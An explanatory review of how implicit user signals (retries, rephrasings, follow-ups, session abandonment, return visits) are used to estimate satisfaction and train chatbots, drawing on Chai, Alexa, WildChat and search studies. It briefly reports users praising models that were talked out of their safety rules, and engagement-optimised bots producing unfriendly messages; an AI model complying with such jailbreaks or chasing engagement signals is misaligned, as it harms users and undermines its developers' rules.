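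The calculation assumes that the same model wrote both answers, neither answer is an error message, and there are no ties. If *s* is the share of users who stop when satisfied, the rule is right (1 + *s*)/2 of the time. The split between users who are curious and users who give up doesn't matter, as long as the rule is right half the time for each group.

| Stop when satisfied | Curious | Give up | Rule is right |
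|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 25% | 15% | 80% |
| 40% | 45% | 15% | 70% |
| 20% | 65% | 15% | 60% |

A single figure for a whole product can therefore obscure large differences between types of conversation. If users often regenerate out of curiosity in romantic scenes but rarely do so when asking for code, pairs from the romantic scenes will be much less reliable.

The coin toss is an assumption that a product's design can make false. According to AI Dungeon's *How are AI responses generated?*, the game ranks several responses, shows the best one and often stores the others for retries. A retry can therefore show an answer that the program had ranked lower. If that ranking matched the preferences of curious and resigned users 70% of the time, they would prefer the last answer to the first in only 30% of cases, and the rule's accuracy would fall to 72% (0.60 + 0.40 ×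 0.30).

A company could try to exclude the users who gave up, for example by dropping sessions that end right after a retry. If this removed all of them and nobody else, accuracy would rise to 85% (0.725/0.85). In practice, it would also drop sessions from satisfied users who took their answer and left. Later methods for estimating satisfaction are meant to correct for this kind of missing evidence.

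Labels that are right 80% of the time can still be useful for training. Nie and colleagues tested how much disagreement between annotators harms a reward model. Three people judged each pair of character replies. The researchers trained one model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one of the three judgements at random as the label. On test pairs with unanimous labels, the first model was right 70.9% of the time and the second 71.0%, compared with 66.8% before training. The unanimous training set was smaller, which may have offset its cleaner labels.

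Nie and colleagues tested the same models on pairs with one randomly chosen judgement. The models' accuracy was 59.0% and 60.2%, barely different from the untrained model's 59.0%. Testing on regeneration pairs would also make it hard to tell models apart. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect reward model agrees with only 80% of them. A model that is right 70% of the time agrees with 62%, and one that is right 80% of the time agrees with 68%, so a ten-point improvement appears as only six points. Errors from retries are probably more harmful in training than random ones, because they may cluster in particular kinds of conversation.

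### Retry labels at Chai

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues reported an early large test of the retry button as a training signal in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). Their chatbot on Chai Research's platform was a version of GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, that had been further trained on novels. They labeled each response 0 if a user had regenerated it and 1 otherwise. They judged each response separately, although regeneration could have supplied pairs of responses to compare.

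They then trained a small language model, GPT-2, to predict the label from a response and the conversation before it. For each user message, the chatbot wrote four candidate responses, and the user saw the one this reward model scored highest. The reward model did not change the chatbot itself.

Irvine and colleagues ran A/B tests comparing a chatbot with a reward model to the same chatbot without one. With 12 million training examples, a reward model trained on retry labels increased the average length of conversations by 20.6%. Training on labels that recorded whether the user continued the conversation increased it by 50.9%. With 1.5 million examples, retry labels increased it by only 8.6%.

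A separate test followed new users for thirty days. It compared three reward models, one predicting that the user would continue the conversation, one predicting that the user would not retry the response, and one predicting both. Retention means the share of users still using the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. All changes are relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

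| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The retry labels barely lengthened conversations but brought back more users than the continuation labels did. If 10% of users had stayed without a reward model, an increase of 24.7% would mean about 12.5% stayed. Retries may have identified responses that people disliked, even when those people kept talking. The advantage of predicting both events over predicting retries alone is less certain, because the margins of error overlap.

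The retry-rate column is harder to explain. The published table labels all three columns "improvement", but the minus signs presumably mean fewer retries. If so, a model trained to avoid retries reduced them no more than one trained to keep people talking. The two models may have learned to avoid many of the same bad responses, though that wouldn't explain the difference in retention.

The two tests also gave different estimates of how much retry labels lengthen conversations, 20.6% in one and 3.6% in the other. The figures aren't directly comparable because the first test normally ran for twelve hours with new and existing users and used a larger reward model. Both averages exclude conversations of more than 100 messages.

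Retention is also a measure of use, so it can't rule out engagement bias. It is easier to justify for an entertainment app than for an assistant that people consult to finish a task. Conversation length is riskier, since *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that optimising for it tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages.

Chai's method also counts a response as good if the user doesn't question it, so it can mislabel bad answers. In a sample of WaLLM conversations, Eltigani and colleagues judged about 9% of the answers unacceptable, and nearly two-thirds of those drew no correction, rephrasing or regeneration.

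Another problem with separate labels is that, unlike pairs, they do not control for differences between conversations. Nie and colleagues found that the balance of positive and negative reactions varied widely between, for example, romantic role-play and image requests. Their reward models could therefore predict a reaction from the kind of conversation alone. This may have done little harm in Chai's system, because all four candidate replies continued the same conversation. But if romantic scenes attracted many retries, a reply that steered the story away from romance could have scored higher for that reason alone.

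### How often people regenerate

Few studies report how often users regenerate an answer. Chai Research gives one of the clearest figures, from when its app served over 70 million responses a day. Users retried about 20% of responses, edited 3% and rated 1%. Conversations had roughly 11 responses, so users retried about two per conversation. Retries were about twenty times as common as ratings, but people use Chai for stories and role-play, where trying alternatives is part of the fun.

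Recent papers add little. In *WaLLM*, requests for a better answer made up 17% to 25% of activity through the chatbot's interactive features, depending on how often people used the service. That activity also includes browsing question lists and checking a leaderboard, so these percentages aren't the share of answers that people regenerated. Nie and colleagues mention regeneration among the behaviours they observe at Meta but don't report its rate or any test of it as a training signal. The signals they tested were whether users continued, reacted with emojis or wrote feedback. No regeneration rate for a general assistant such as ChatGPT seems to be public, and the 20% at Chai is a poor substitute.

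### Asking the user to compare

A product can avoid some of the guesswork by asking users to compare the two answers. Cooper and Zafiroglu described how ChatGPT users in 2023 were asked whether a regenerated answer was better, worse or the same. Someone who regenerated out of curiosity could report that the first answer was better, and someone about to give up could choose "same". In the invented mix above, honest replies from everyone would replace the 40% of coin tosses with real judgements.

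The question worked badly when there was no first answer to judge. *Extend* came from a user who had seen only an error message and asked for an "other" option. In *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, a developer made the same complaint and pointed out that "better" could refer to speed as well as content. Speed does affect how people react to a chatbot; at Chai, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

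Some products collect comparisons without waiting for a user to retry. AI Dungeon occasionally has players who have opted in choose the best of several responses. Because the program sets the timing, the comparisons don't come only from moments when a player wanted something else. The player can also see all the candidates before choosing. But a user who has to choose one can't report that every option is bad, and *Stupid Feature* objects to having to pick between two wrong answers.

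Google describes a more complete record in the feedback policy for AI Studio, its tool for trying out models. When users compare responses, Google stores all the options they saw, the one they preferred, and technical details, including which model generated the response. A company that kept similar records of ordinary retries could exclude pairs written by different models and identify the answer the user kept. It would still have to ask or guess whether the user retried out of displeasure or curiosity.

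## Rephrasing, correcting and following up

Users who write another message often explain what was missing, which they can't do by pressing the retry button. The new message may repeat the request, correct the answer, add a preference or move on to the next step. Engineers first had to tell these kinds of message apart in web search, where people often type several queries in a row.

### Repeated queries in web search

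Search companies used to treat a click on a result as a sign of satisfaction, especially if the user stayed on the page for 30 seconds. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) gives an example where this fails. A day after an accident in Greenfield, Minnesota, someone searched for "greenfield, mn accident" and spent 36 seconds on a page about a different accident two years earlier. That click would have suggested satisfaction, but the person then searched for "woman dies in a fatal accident in greenfield, minnesota" and clicked on a report of the recent accident.

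Hassan and colleagues propose treating a query as failed if the user enters a similar one within five minutes. In a week of search logs, queries that were soon followed by another with a word in common had a click rate 39% below average, but when the overlapping query came more than five minutes later, the click rate was 29% above average. People who searched for "christmas crafts for kids", for example, often clicked on a result and later looked for related ideas such as snowman crafts.

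Shared words are a crude measure of similarity between queries. "Weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city" have four of their five words in common but ask for different things. Someone who looks up the heights of several celebrities types one "how tall is" query after another, moving on each time because the last query worked. Hassan and colleagues reduced the errors this measure causes by treating phrases like "new york city" as single units and by comparing the search results for the two queries.

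They then tested how well clicks and reformulations predict satisfaction on about 6,000 pairs of queries. At least three annotators reviewed each pair to judge whether the first query had satisfied the user.

| Evidence used to predict satisfaction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any click | 38.9% |
| A click followed by at least 30 seconds on the page | 56.1% |
| Whether the next query was a reformulation | 79.2% |
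| Reformulation and clicks, combined by a trained classifier | 84.2% |

The other published figures imply that roughly 60% of the queries in this test had failed, so always guessing "dissatisfied" would have done better than either click rule in the table. Reformulation did much better than guessing. When it indicated dissatisfaction, the annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, but it identified only 68.4% of the dissatisfied queries because some users try something else instead of rewording.

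The 97.6% figure is probably too high. The annotators saw the next query when they judged the first, so they could have inferred that the user was unhappy from the rewording itself. Hassan and colleagues also build part of the conclusion into their definition of a reformulation, which is a query that modifies an earlier one "in hope of retrieving better results".

A second dataset avoids this problem because the searchers rated their own success. It contains 7,628 search tasks by 218 people. Tasks with one query succeeded 89.8% of the time, and the rate fell steadily to 71.3% for tasks with five. Even so, 79% of the tasks with two to five queries succeeded. A second query is therefore a reasonable sign that the first results fell short, but it does not reliably predict that the whole search will fail.

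The wording of the queries helped to distinguish failed tasks from successful ones. In failed tasks, people tended to reword the same idea slightly, while in successful ones the last query differed more from the one before, often because it contained something the user had just learned. One person looking for practice tests for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, found the name "powerprep" on a page and searched for that. Successful searchers also waited longer between queries, an average of 91 seconds compared with 73 for unsuccessful ones. Both averages are well under five minutes, so the simple rule would count most of these informed second queries as complaints.

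### How Alexa learned from reworded requests

A reworded request to a voice assistant is usually easier to interpret than a second web search, because the user hears at once if the wrong song is playing. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon used such requests to correct Alexa's mistakes without paying people to label them.

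Suppose Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and can't find the artist. Some users give up, but others repeat the request more clearly as "play imagine dragons". If enough people do this, Amazon's system can learn to replace the first request with the second before Alexa interprets it.

1. It divides three months of anonymised logs into sessions. A session here is a series of requests from one customer to one device, with no more than 45 seconds between them.
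2. It converts each request into a structured interpretation. "Play despicable me", for instance, becomes a request to play music with "despicable me" as the album name. Different wordings with the same meaning can then count together.
3. It labels the end of each session. A session ends in failure if the user's last words were "stop" or something similar, or if the user left after Alexa reported an error. All other sessions end in success.
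4. It counts how often each interpretation led to each of the others, to success and to failure.
5. For each request, it looks for the later request that most often brought sessions to a successful end.

The counts form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. Success and failure are *absorbing states*, meaning that a session that reaches one of them stays there. Let *Q* be the table of probabilities of moving from one request to another. The matrix *N* = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix, then gives the average number of times that a session starting at request *i* visits request *j*. If *r*(*j*) is the probability that success comes directly after *j*, the score for replacing *i* with *j* is

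*N*(*i*, *j*) × *r*(*j*).

This is the probability that a session starting with *i* ends in success with *j* as its last request. If *i* has the highest score, the system leaves the request unchanged.

Ponnusamy and colleagues illustrate this with three sessions in which people wanted the album *Despicable Me*. Four steps follow the failed request in the log. One repeats it, one leads to failure, and two lead to different requests, so each step has a probability of 25%. A repeat returns the user to the same point, so the other three outcomes each have a long-run probability of one in three. Both of the different requests eventually led to "play despicable me", which succeeded, so that request scores 2/3. The original scores 0 because no session succeeded directly after it. The real system required data from more users and more sessions before using a replacement.

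Amazon stored the replacements in a table that it updated every day. Alexa applied them without asking the user to confirm, because asking would also have annoyed the user. Annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 replacements to be accurate, and twelve replacements improved the user's experience for every one that made it worse. In an A/B test lasting more than two weeks, the failure rate of the requests that the system rewrote fell by over 30%.

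The method has trouble when users change their minds. Alexa learned to replace "play carter five by lil wayne" with "play carter four by lil wayne". Ponnusamy and colleagues suspect that the newer album was temporarily unavailable, so people settled for a similar one. These sessions counted as successes because they ended without a problem, even though the users never got what they had asked for. In other cases, people tried so many requests that the system chose a generic one, such as "shuffle my songs".

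"Stop" is ambiguous too, because a person may stop a song they liked when dinner is ready. The 45-second limit should remove many of these cases, since a "stop" after three minutes of listening falls outside the session that contains the original request.

### Finding what to fix and how to fix it

Replacing whole requests works best for common mistakes, because rare requests appear in too few sessions to learn from. Park and colleagues therefore used similar evidence to retrain part of the software that interprets requests. They used signs of dissatisfaction, such as an interruption, to find the interpretations that needed fixing, and took the corrections from users' successful rephrasings.

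They started with two existing Amazon tools, one that marked turns as defective and another that recognised rephrasings. They then trained a first model to predict the defect mark using only information available to the interpreting software. If that information was enough to predict a failure, the software could in principle learn to avoid it. This step mattered because only 14.3% of defects in a hand-checked sample came from misinterpretation, while 29.8% came from mishearing the words and 24.8% from a bad response to a request that Alexa had understood. After the model filtered the defects, the share due to misinterpretation rose to 39.0%.

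Park and colleagues trained a second model on more than 8 million pairs, each a defective request followed by a rephrasing that worked. They assumed that the interpretation that worked for the rephrasing was also right for the original, and trained the model to choose it from a list of candidates. The model could then suggest corrections for failed requests that nobody had rephrased.

In one example, a user asked Alexa, "What's the weather at Mission Beach today?" Alexa replied that there weren't any missions near Long Beach. The user then asked about the weather in San Diego and got a forecast. From many exchanges like this, the second model can learn that the first request belonged to the weather service, not to general questions. When later tested on this request, the retrained software chose the weather service and San Diego as the location. The correction is slightly imperfect because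 the user wanted the weather at one beach and accepted a forecast for the whole city.

As Park and colleagues intended, the retrained software interpreted over 99% of requests exactly as before. Annotators compared 2,000 requests where the two versions differed. The new interpretation was better in 367 cases and worse in 196, and in most of the rest the two were equally good or equally bad. In an A/B test of about 20 types of request, the share of requests marked as defective, among those the versions interpreted differently, fell from 72.9% to 42.2%.

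That second result is much larger, but the same tool supplied the training labels and marked the defects in the test. A retrained system could partly have learned to avoid whatever the tool marks, even when the tool is wrong. The annotators' comparison is smaller but independent of the tool, so it is better evidence that users benefited.

Both Alexa systems depend on the user wanting the same thing in both requests. This is usually a safe assumption when someone repeats the name of a band, but it is less safe in conversations with language models, where people often work out what they want as they go.

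### Feedback in chat logs

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, by Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi, examines two public collections of conversations. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS comes from a website for comparing language models, so many of its users are testing the models instead of trying to get something done.

Liu, Zhang and Choi sorted users' messages into five kinds of feedback, which they took from an earlier study, and a category for messages with no feedback. In each of the invented examples below, a user has asked for a quick vegetarian dinner.

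| Kind of feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Perfect, thank you." |
| Rephrasing | "I need something without meat that I can make fast." |
| Reporting an error without correcting it | "That's not right." |
| Reporting an error and correcting it | "Chicken isn't vegetarian. Use beans." |
| Asking for missing information | "How long do the beans take?" |

Every category except praise counts as negative. The last category is doubtful as a negative signal, since a user may ask about cooking time because the recipe was incomplete or because they like it and have started cooking.

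Under these definitions, feedback was very common. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained some, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Praise was rare throughout. The Google study of programmers looked for a positive or negative tone instead and found it far less often, which shows how much the measured rate of feedback depends on the definition.

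The LMSYS figures can't be used to estimate how common feedback is in general, because the researchers reused conversations that the earlier study had picked for containing feedback. The 34 WildChat conversations were a tiny random sample, and a few long conversations could account for many of the later messages. Two of the researchers independently labelled 54 of the conversations. Their agreement on whether a message contained feedback was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.60 when they also had to choose the kind of feedback.

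The automatic classifier did much worse. Liu, Zhang and Choi gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each conversation along with instructions and examples. On the fully labelled conversations, it found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback. It was right about whether a message contained feedback 41.6% of the time. About two-thirds of the messages in that test contained feedback, so always answering "yes" would have been more accurate.

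When the classifier sorted messages into positive, negative and neutral, only 30% of the messages it labeled negative had a negative human label. A set of complaints collected with such a classifier will probably include many ordinary messages.

Praise was also a bad guide to good behaviour. In LMSYS, the messages that led to praise scored lowest on a quality rubric with criteria such as whether the request is specific, averaging 0.18 out of 1 compared with 0.31 for random messages. The researchers read these messages and found many attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, in which users praised the model for complying. A company that rewarded every answer followed by praise would therefore reward some answers that broke those rules.

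### Training on what users said was wrong

A complaint such as "Chicken isn't vegetarian" contains more information than a thumbs-down, so it should be more useful for training. To test this, Liu, Zhang and Choi collected messages whose answers had drawn negative feedback, according to the classifier. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new answer to each message, given either the message alone or the message with the old answer and the user's feedback.

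They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of these new answers at a time. For comparison, they also trained the models on new answers to randomly chosen messages. They tested another method, KTO, which used the old answers and made those followed by praise more likely and those followed by complaints less likely.

GPT-4 graded the trained models on two sets of questions, with higher scores being better. MT-Bench has 80 short questions that people wrote to test models. WildBench has 1,024 real user requests, of which the researchers used 500. Its requests are usually more complex than MT-Bench's questions and, on average, more than five times as long.

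| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| **From LMSYS** | | | | |
| KTO | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| New answers to random messages | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| New answers after complaints, feedback hidden | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| New answers after complaints, feedback shown | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
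| **From WildChat** | | | | |
| KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random messages | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, feedback hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, feedback shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model, since even new answers to random messages raised every score. On MT-Bench, showing GPT-4o-mini the feedback helped further in three of the four cases and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, it lowered the score in all four, and Vicuna ended up below its score before training.

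Choosing messages that had drawn complaints wasn't clearly useful either. With the feedback hidden, it helped Vicuna on MT-Bench but hurt Mistral, and on WildBench it never did better than choosing messages at random.

A separate comparison suggests why the feedback could do harm. Liu, Zhang and Choi used a reward model to directly compare new answers written with and without the feedback. When the reward model was given only the original message, it scored the answer written with the feedback higher in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. When it was also given the feedback, these shares rose to 48% and 44%. The answers had apparently changed to suit the second message, which made them a worse match for the first.

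A user might ask for a short email to a customer, read it and write, "Add a paragraph about the price." GPT-4o-mini would use the feedback to write a longer email with the price. Training would then teach the small model to answer a request for a short email with a long one. This would hurt its performance on WildBench, where requests tend to state exactly what the user wants. Liu, Zhang and Choi offer a similar explanation, that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

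The poor classifier could also explain part of the result. If only 30% of the messages labelled as complaints in the training data were real complaints, most of the feedback consisted of ordinary next requests. The experiment therefore fairly tests what a company would get from automatic labels of this quality, but it may underestimate what the company could learn from accurately labelled complaints.

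In one version of the abstract of *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi also claim that the value of feedback depends largely on the quality of the user's first message. The abstract in the conference proceedings omits this claim, and the experiments don't test it directly, because none compares training on clear and vague messages from the same collection. The claim is still plausible, since a vague request can itself lead to the user's complaint.

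Comparing the two collections gives the claim only mixed support. The messages that drew complaints were of higher quality in WildChat than in LMSYS, with average scores of 0.32 and 0.23. On MT-Bench, showing the feedback raised scores by about half a point with WildChat data and by 0.15 or less with LMSYS data, as the claim would predict. On WildBench, however, showing the feedback lowered scores more with WildChat data. Mistral lost 20 points with WildChat data and 7.5 with LMSYS data.

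### Refinements and follow-ups

Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler classification in *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*, published on Technical Disclosure Commons, a website where inventors can make their ideas public. With the user's permission, a language model would label each message after an answer as either a *refinement*, which tries to fix a failure in the answer and counts as negative, or a *follow-up*, which shows that the answer met the user's goal and counts as positive. Reinforcement learning would then make answers that lead to refinements less likely.

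Most users respond to a good answer by asking their next question rather than praising it, so the proposal would collect positive evidence that a search for praise misses. If someone asks how to install a program and then how to configure it, the installation probably worked.

These classes are hard to apply because each combines something the log records with something it doesn't. A classifier can detect whether the second message changes the first request or builds on the answer, but that doesn't establish whether the answer failed. A user may change the request after a good answer or build on one that failed.

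Suppose a user asks for a week's itinerary in Portugal, and the assistant suggests Lisbon, Porto and two days on the coast. The user realises that they only look forward to the coast and writes, "Redo this with only coastal towns." The itinerary helped the user find out what they wanted, just as the page that mentioned "powerprep" helped the searcher. But because the message changes the original request, a classifier would probably call it a refinement and count the itinerary as a failure. Much of the pushback that coding agents get on how a website looks is probably of this kind.

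Penalising such messages could favour duller assistants. Suppose assistants A and B each give 1,000 answers, and users send a refinement whenever an answer is wrong or gives them a new idea. A gets 50 answers wrong, and 20% of its good answers give users a new idea, so it receives 240 refinements. B gets 150 wrong, but only 4% of its good answers give users a new idea, so it receives 184. B would score better despite making three times as many mistakes.

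Checking whether the second message repeats a requirement or adds one would help in interpreting it. If the user asked for coastal towns at the start, "only coastal towns" is a justified complaint. If the requirement is new, the message shows what the user wants now but is weak evidence of the first answer's quality. A company could still use the message to train the assistant to respond well to it, but shouldn't teach the assistant to add coastal towns to every itinerary.

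Even this test needs judgement, because some requirements are so obvious that a good assistant should meet them without being told. A user who asks for a chart and then has to ask for labels on its axes has added a requirement, yet most people would blame the assistant. This problem was rare with the Alexa systems, because requests like "play imagine dragons" have few unstated requirements.

The opposite error is to read a follow-up as approval when the answer was wrong. Suppose a user asks which of two train tickets is refundable, and the assistant names the wrong one. The user replies, "Great, thanks! How do I book it?" This is a follow-up, and the thanks make it look even more positive. The user may discover the mistake weeks later at the ticket office and never mention it to the assistant. Training that treats the reply as positive feedback would reward the false answer.

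Such cases may be common, since users in the WhatsApp study left most of the unacceptable answers unchallenged. They are also likely to be most frequent in subjects users know least about, such as law or medicine, because people can correct only the mistakes they recognise. A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because the user's message does express satisfaction. To find the error, someone would have to check the ticket rules, or the company would need a record of what happened when the user asked for the refund.

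## Leaving a session

Leaving is the most common user action and the least informative, because every user eventually leaves and most don't say whether the assistant helped. A user may thank the assistant and leave whether its advice about a train ticket was right or wrong. A company can compare sessions that contain an interruption or a retry with sessions that don't, but every session ends with the user leaving, so it can't make that comparison here. It has to rely on what users did before leaving and on when, if ever, they come back.

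Users often leave a session after sending only one message. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) reports this for 63% of the 100,000 English WildChat conversations it studied.

Counting departures can also make good answers look bad. The departure rate, or the share of answers after which the user leaves, is one divided by the average number of turns in a session. An assistant that resolves a question in one turn has a departure rate of 100%, while one that needs four turns for the same question has a rate of 25%.

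### Deciding when a session has ended

Closing a chat window doesn't reliably mark the end of a session, because some people leave the window open for days and others close it on a laptop and continue on their phone. A common solution is to count a session as over once it has had no new activity for a set time. Amazon's limit for Alexa was 45 seconds. For web search, *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) counted a query as abandoned if no click or other query followed within 24 hours.

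Suppose someone asks for a cake recipe at 3 p.m., writes at 4:10 p.m. that the middle is still raw, and asks for an icing recipe at 3:30 p.m. the next day. The assistant answers all three messages.

| Time limit | Sessions | Share of answers followed by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 | 100% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 67% |
| 24 hours | 1 | 33% |

With the 30-minute limit, the complaint about the raw cake starts a new session, so the first session looks successful because it contains no complaint. The 24-hour limit puts the complaint in the same session as the recipe, but it also adds the icing to that session, and the company has to wait a day to learn that the session is over.

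Researchers' definitions can change the rate even more. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016), 60 people entered 607 queries for 274 tasks and clicked on nothing after 576 of the queries. Williams and colleagues count all 576 (95%) as abandoned. If a later query for the same task ruled out abandonment, only the last query of each task could count as abandoned, or at most 45% of all queries. The 24-hour rule would allow at most one abandoned query per person, or about 10%, assuming that everyone did their tasks in one sitting.

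Pauses cause a similar problem when researchers measure how long sessions last. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues left out every stretch of more than two minutes in which neither the user nor the agent did anything. This removes lunch breaks, but also the five minutes a careful programmer spends reading the agent's changes.

### Good abandonment in web search

Li, Huffman and Tokuda introduced the idea of good abandonment to search research because results pages had begun to show weather forecasts, share prices and phone numbers directly. They sampled 3,600 abandoned queries from a week of Google's 2008 logs and judged whether an ideal results page could have met each user's need without a click. "1 USD in GBP" passed, while "free ringtones" failed because the user presumably wanted a download. The table gives the share of abandoned queries that passed or might have passed.

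| Country | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

The researchers then checked what Google had shown. On average, the results page clearly or possibly answered 70% of these queries on phones and 56% on computers. But someone who searched for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport didn't get the short answer they wanted.

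Li and colleagues describe the percentages in the table as an upper bound, because an ideal results page would answer more queries than the real one did. But they had to guess what each user wanted, and such guesses can also miss good abandonments. For example, one of the researchers searched for "iupui" on his phone while watching a basketball game in which IUPUI was playing. He only wanted the university's full name, which the results page showed him. He and his colleagues would have classed that query as a search for the university's website, which needs a click.

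Williams and colleagues tried to identify satisfied users from their swipes and how long each part of the page was visible. They trained a classifier on these measurements from 60 participants, who did short tasks, such as converting a measurement or finding a sports score, and rated their satisfaction after each. They repeated the test on queries from a phone assistant's logs that had received no clicks. Paid judges estimated satisfaction with these queries from the query itself, a screenshot and the queries before and after.

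| Method | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy on logged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "dissatisfied" | 68% | 55% |
| Guess "satisfied" unless the user reworded the query | 61% | 53% |
| Classifier using queries and session history | 73% | 64% |
| Classifier using swipes and visibility | 70% | 64% |
| Classifier using both | 75% | 68% |

The best classifier beat a baseline that always predicted dissatisfaction by 7 points in the experiment and 13 on the logs. When it predicted that a user was satisfied, it was right only 59% of the time in the experiment and 63% on the logs. A company that used these predictions as positive feedback would reward many answers that had failed.

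The individual signals were weak but plausible. Total time on the page did not correlate significantly with satisfaction. In the logs, users seemed slightly more satisfied when an answer box stayed visible for longer, and less satisfied when they spent longer on the ordinary results. Swiping was weakly associated with lower satisfaction in both datasets.

These accuracy figures don't show how well the method works on people who have really left, because many of the "abandoned" queries led to another query. If a participant was satisfied with a task, the researchers labelled the last query satisfied and all earlier ones dissatisfied. A classifier that uses whether the user reworded the query can therefore label many of the earlier ones correctly from that feature alone. It is probably harder to tell whether someone who has stopped was satisfied.

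Williams and colleagues left out clues that the search engine controls, such as whether the page contained a weather box. Adding such clues raised accuracy to 78% in the experiment and 70% on the logs. But a search engine trained to score well on the classifier might learn to show weather boxes to people who hadn't asked about the weather. Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, point out that earlier studies had predicted good abandonment only offline, from hand-labelled data. Those studies can't show how a live search engine would change if it were scored this way.

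### Assistants that answer in full

Li and colleagues thought no results page could satisfy someone who searched for "how to ace an amazon phone interview", because the answer needs more detail than a page of links can hold. A language-model assistant can write the whole answer, so many requests that once ended with a click on a good website can now end without any further action from the user. For this reason, Aliannejadi and colleagues expect abandonment to be more of a problem for systems that generate answers.

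Viewing time is also harder to interpret in a chat than on a search results page. A results page separates the answer box from the ordinary links, so researchers can compare the time users spend on each. A chat answer has no such division, and a user who keeps it on screen for two minutes may be reading with interest or looking for the one sentence they need.

### Failures without a complaint

Potts and Sudhof tried to estimate how many conversations fail without any sign from the user. Three language models first marked events in each conversation, such as a factual error or an expression of frustration. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, then used the list of events to decide whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted.

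It labelled 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations as failures. In 79% of these, the failure was *invisible*, meaning the user didn't notice it or didn't react. The user reacted to the failure in 12% of cases, and in the remaining 9% reacted to some problems but not others. If these labels are right, a company that looked only for complaints would miss most of its assistant's failures.

The most common pattern among the invisible failures was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting what they needed or mentioning a problem. Another common pattern was a confident wrong answer that the user accepted, as in the train-ticket example.

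The walkaway label is hard to trust. Opus and GPT-5.4 labelled a test set of 10,000 conversations. They agreed on whether the label applied 91% of the time when both worked from the lists of events, but only 49% of the time when both read the conversations themselves. The lists made the models more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because a list can misrepresent what happened.

The 79% also depends on how many conversations had only one user message. These conversations can't contain a reaction to the answer, so any failure in them is invisible by definition. In conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible.

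The WildChat answers came from models of 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The invisibility of these failures is weak evidence about today's users, because no user saw the new answers or had a chance to complain. Opus was also one of the four models, so it judged some of its own answers.

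Silence probably means different things in different subjects. Of the ten most common subjects, software development was the most strongly associated with visible failures, perhaps because programmers can run the code and see it break. A programmer's silence may therefore be slightly better evidence of success than silence from someone who asked about history.

### What a later return adds

When a user leaves without comment, how soon they return, if at all, may still serve as feedback. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, measured this at Apple. They sampled one interaction from each of about 14,000 people who used a voice assistant on a smartphone during two weeks in August 2021. Human reviewers judged about 80% of the responses helpful. The researchers then compared how soon users came back after helpful and unhelpful responses.

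Heavy users return sooner whatever happens, so the researchers weighted the two groups to make them similar in earlier activity, type of request, device and time of day. Some users hadn't returned by the end of the study. Leaving them out would have removed many of the people most likely to have given up, so the researchers counted them for as long as the data covered them, as in the minute-by-minute method for interruptions.

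An unhelpful response made users less likely to return. The effect peaked at 3.2 percentage points about 24 hours after the interaction, was statistically significant from 8 to 65 hours, and was no longer significant by about a week. Users were also active on fewer of the next three days, but the effect over 14 days was smaller and not always significant. Xiu and colleagues suggest that a bad experience mainly discourages people from asking again at the same hour on the following days, such as when they would normally start navigation to work.

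This was not a randomised experiment, so other differences could explain part of the gap. People with an unusual request may be more likely to get a poor response and less likely to need the assistant the next day. The weighting should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

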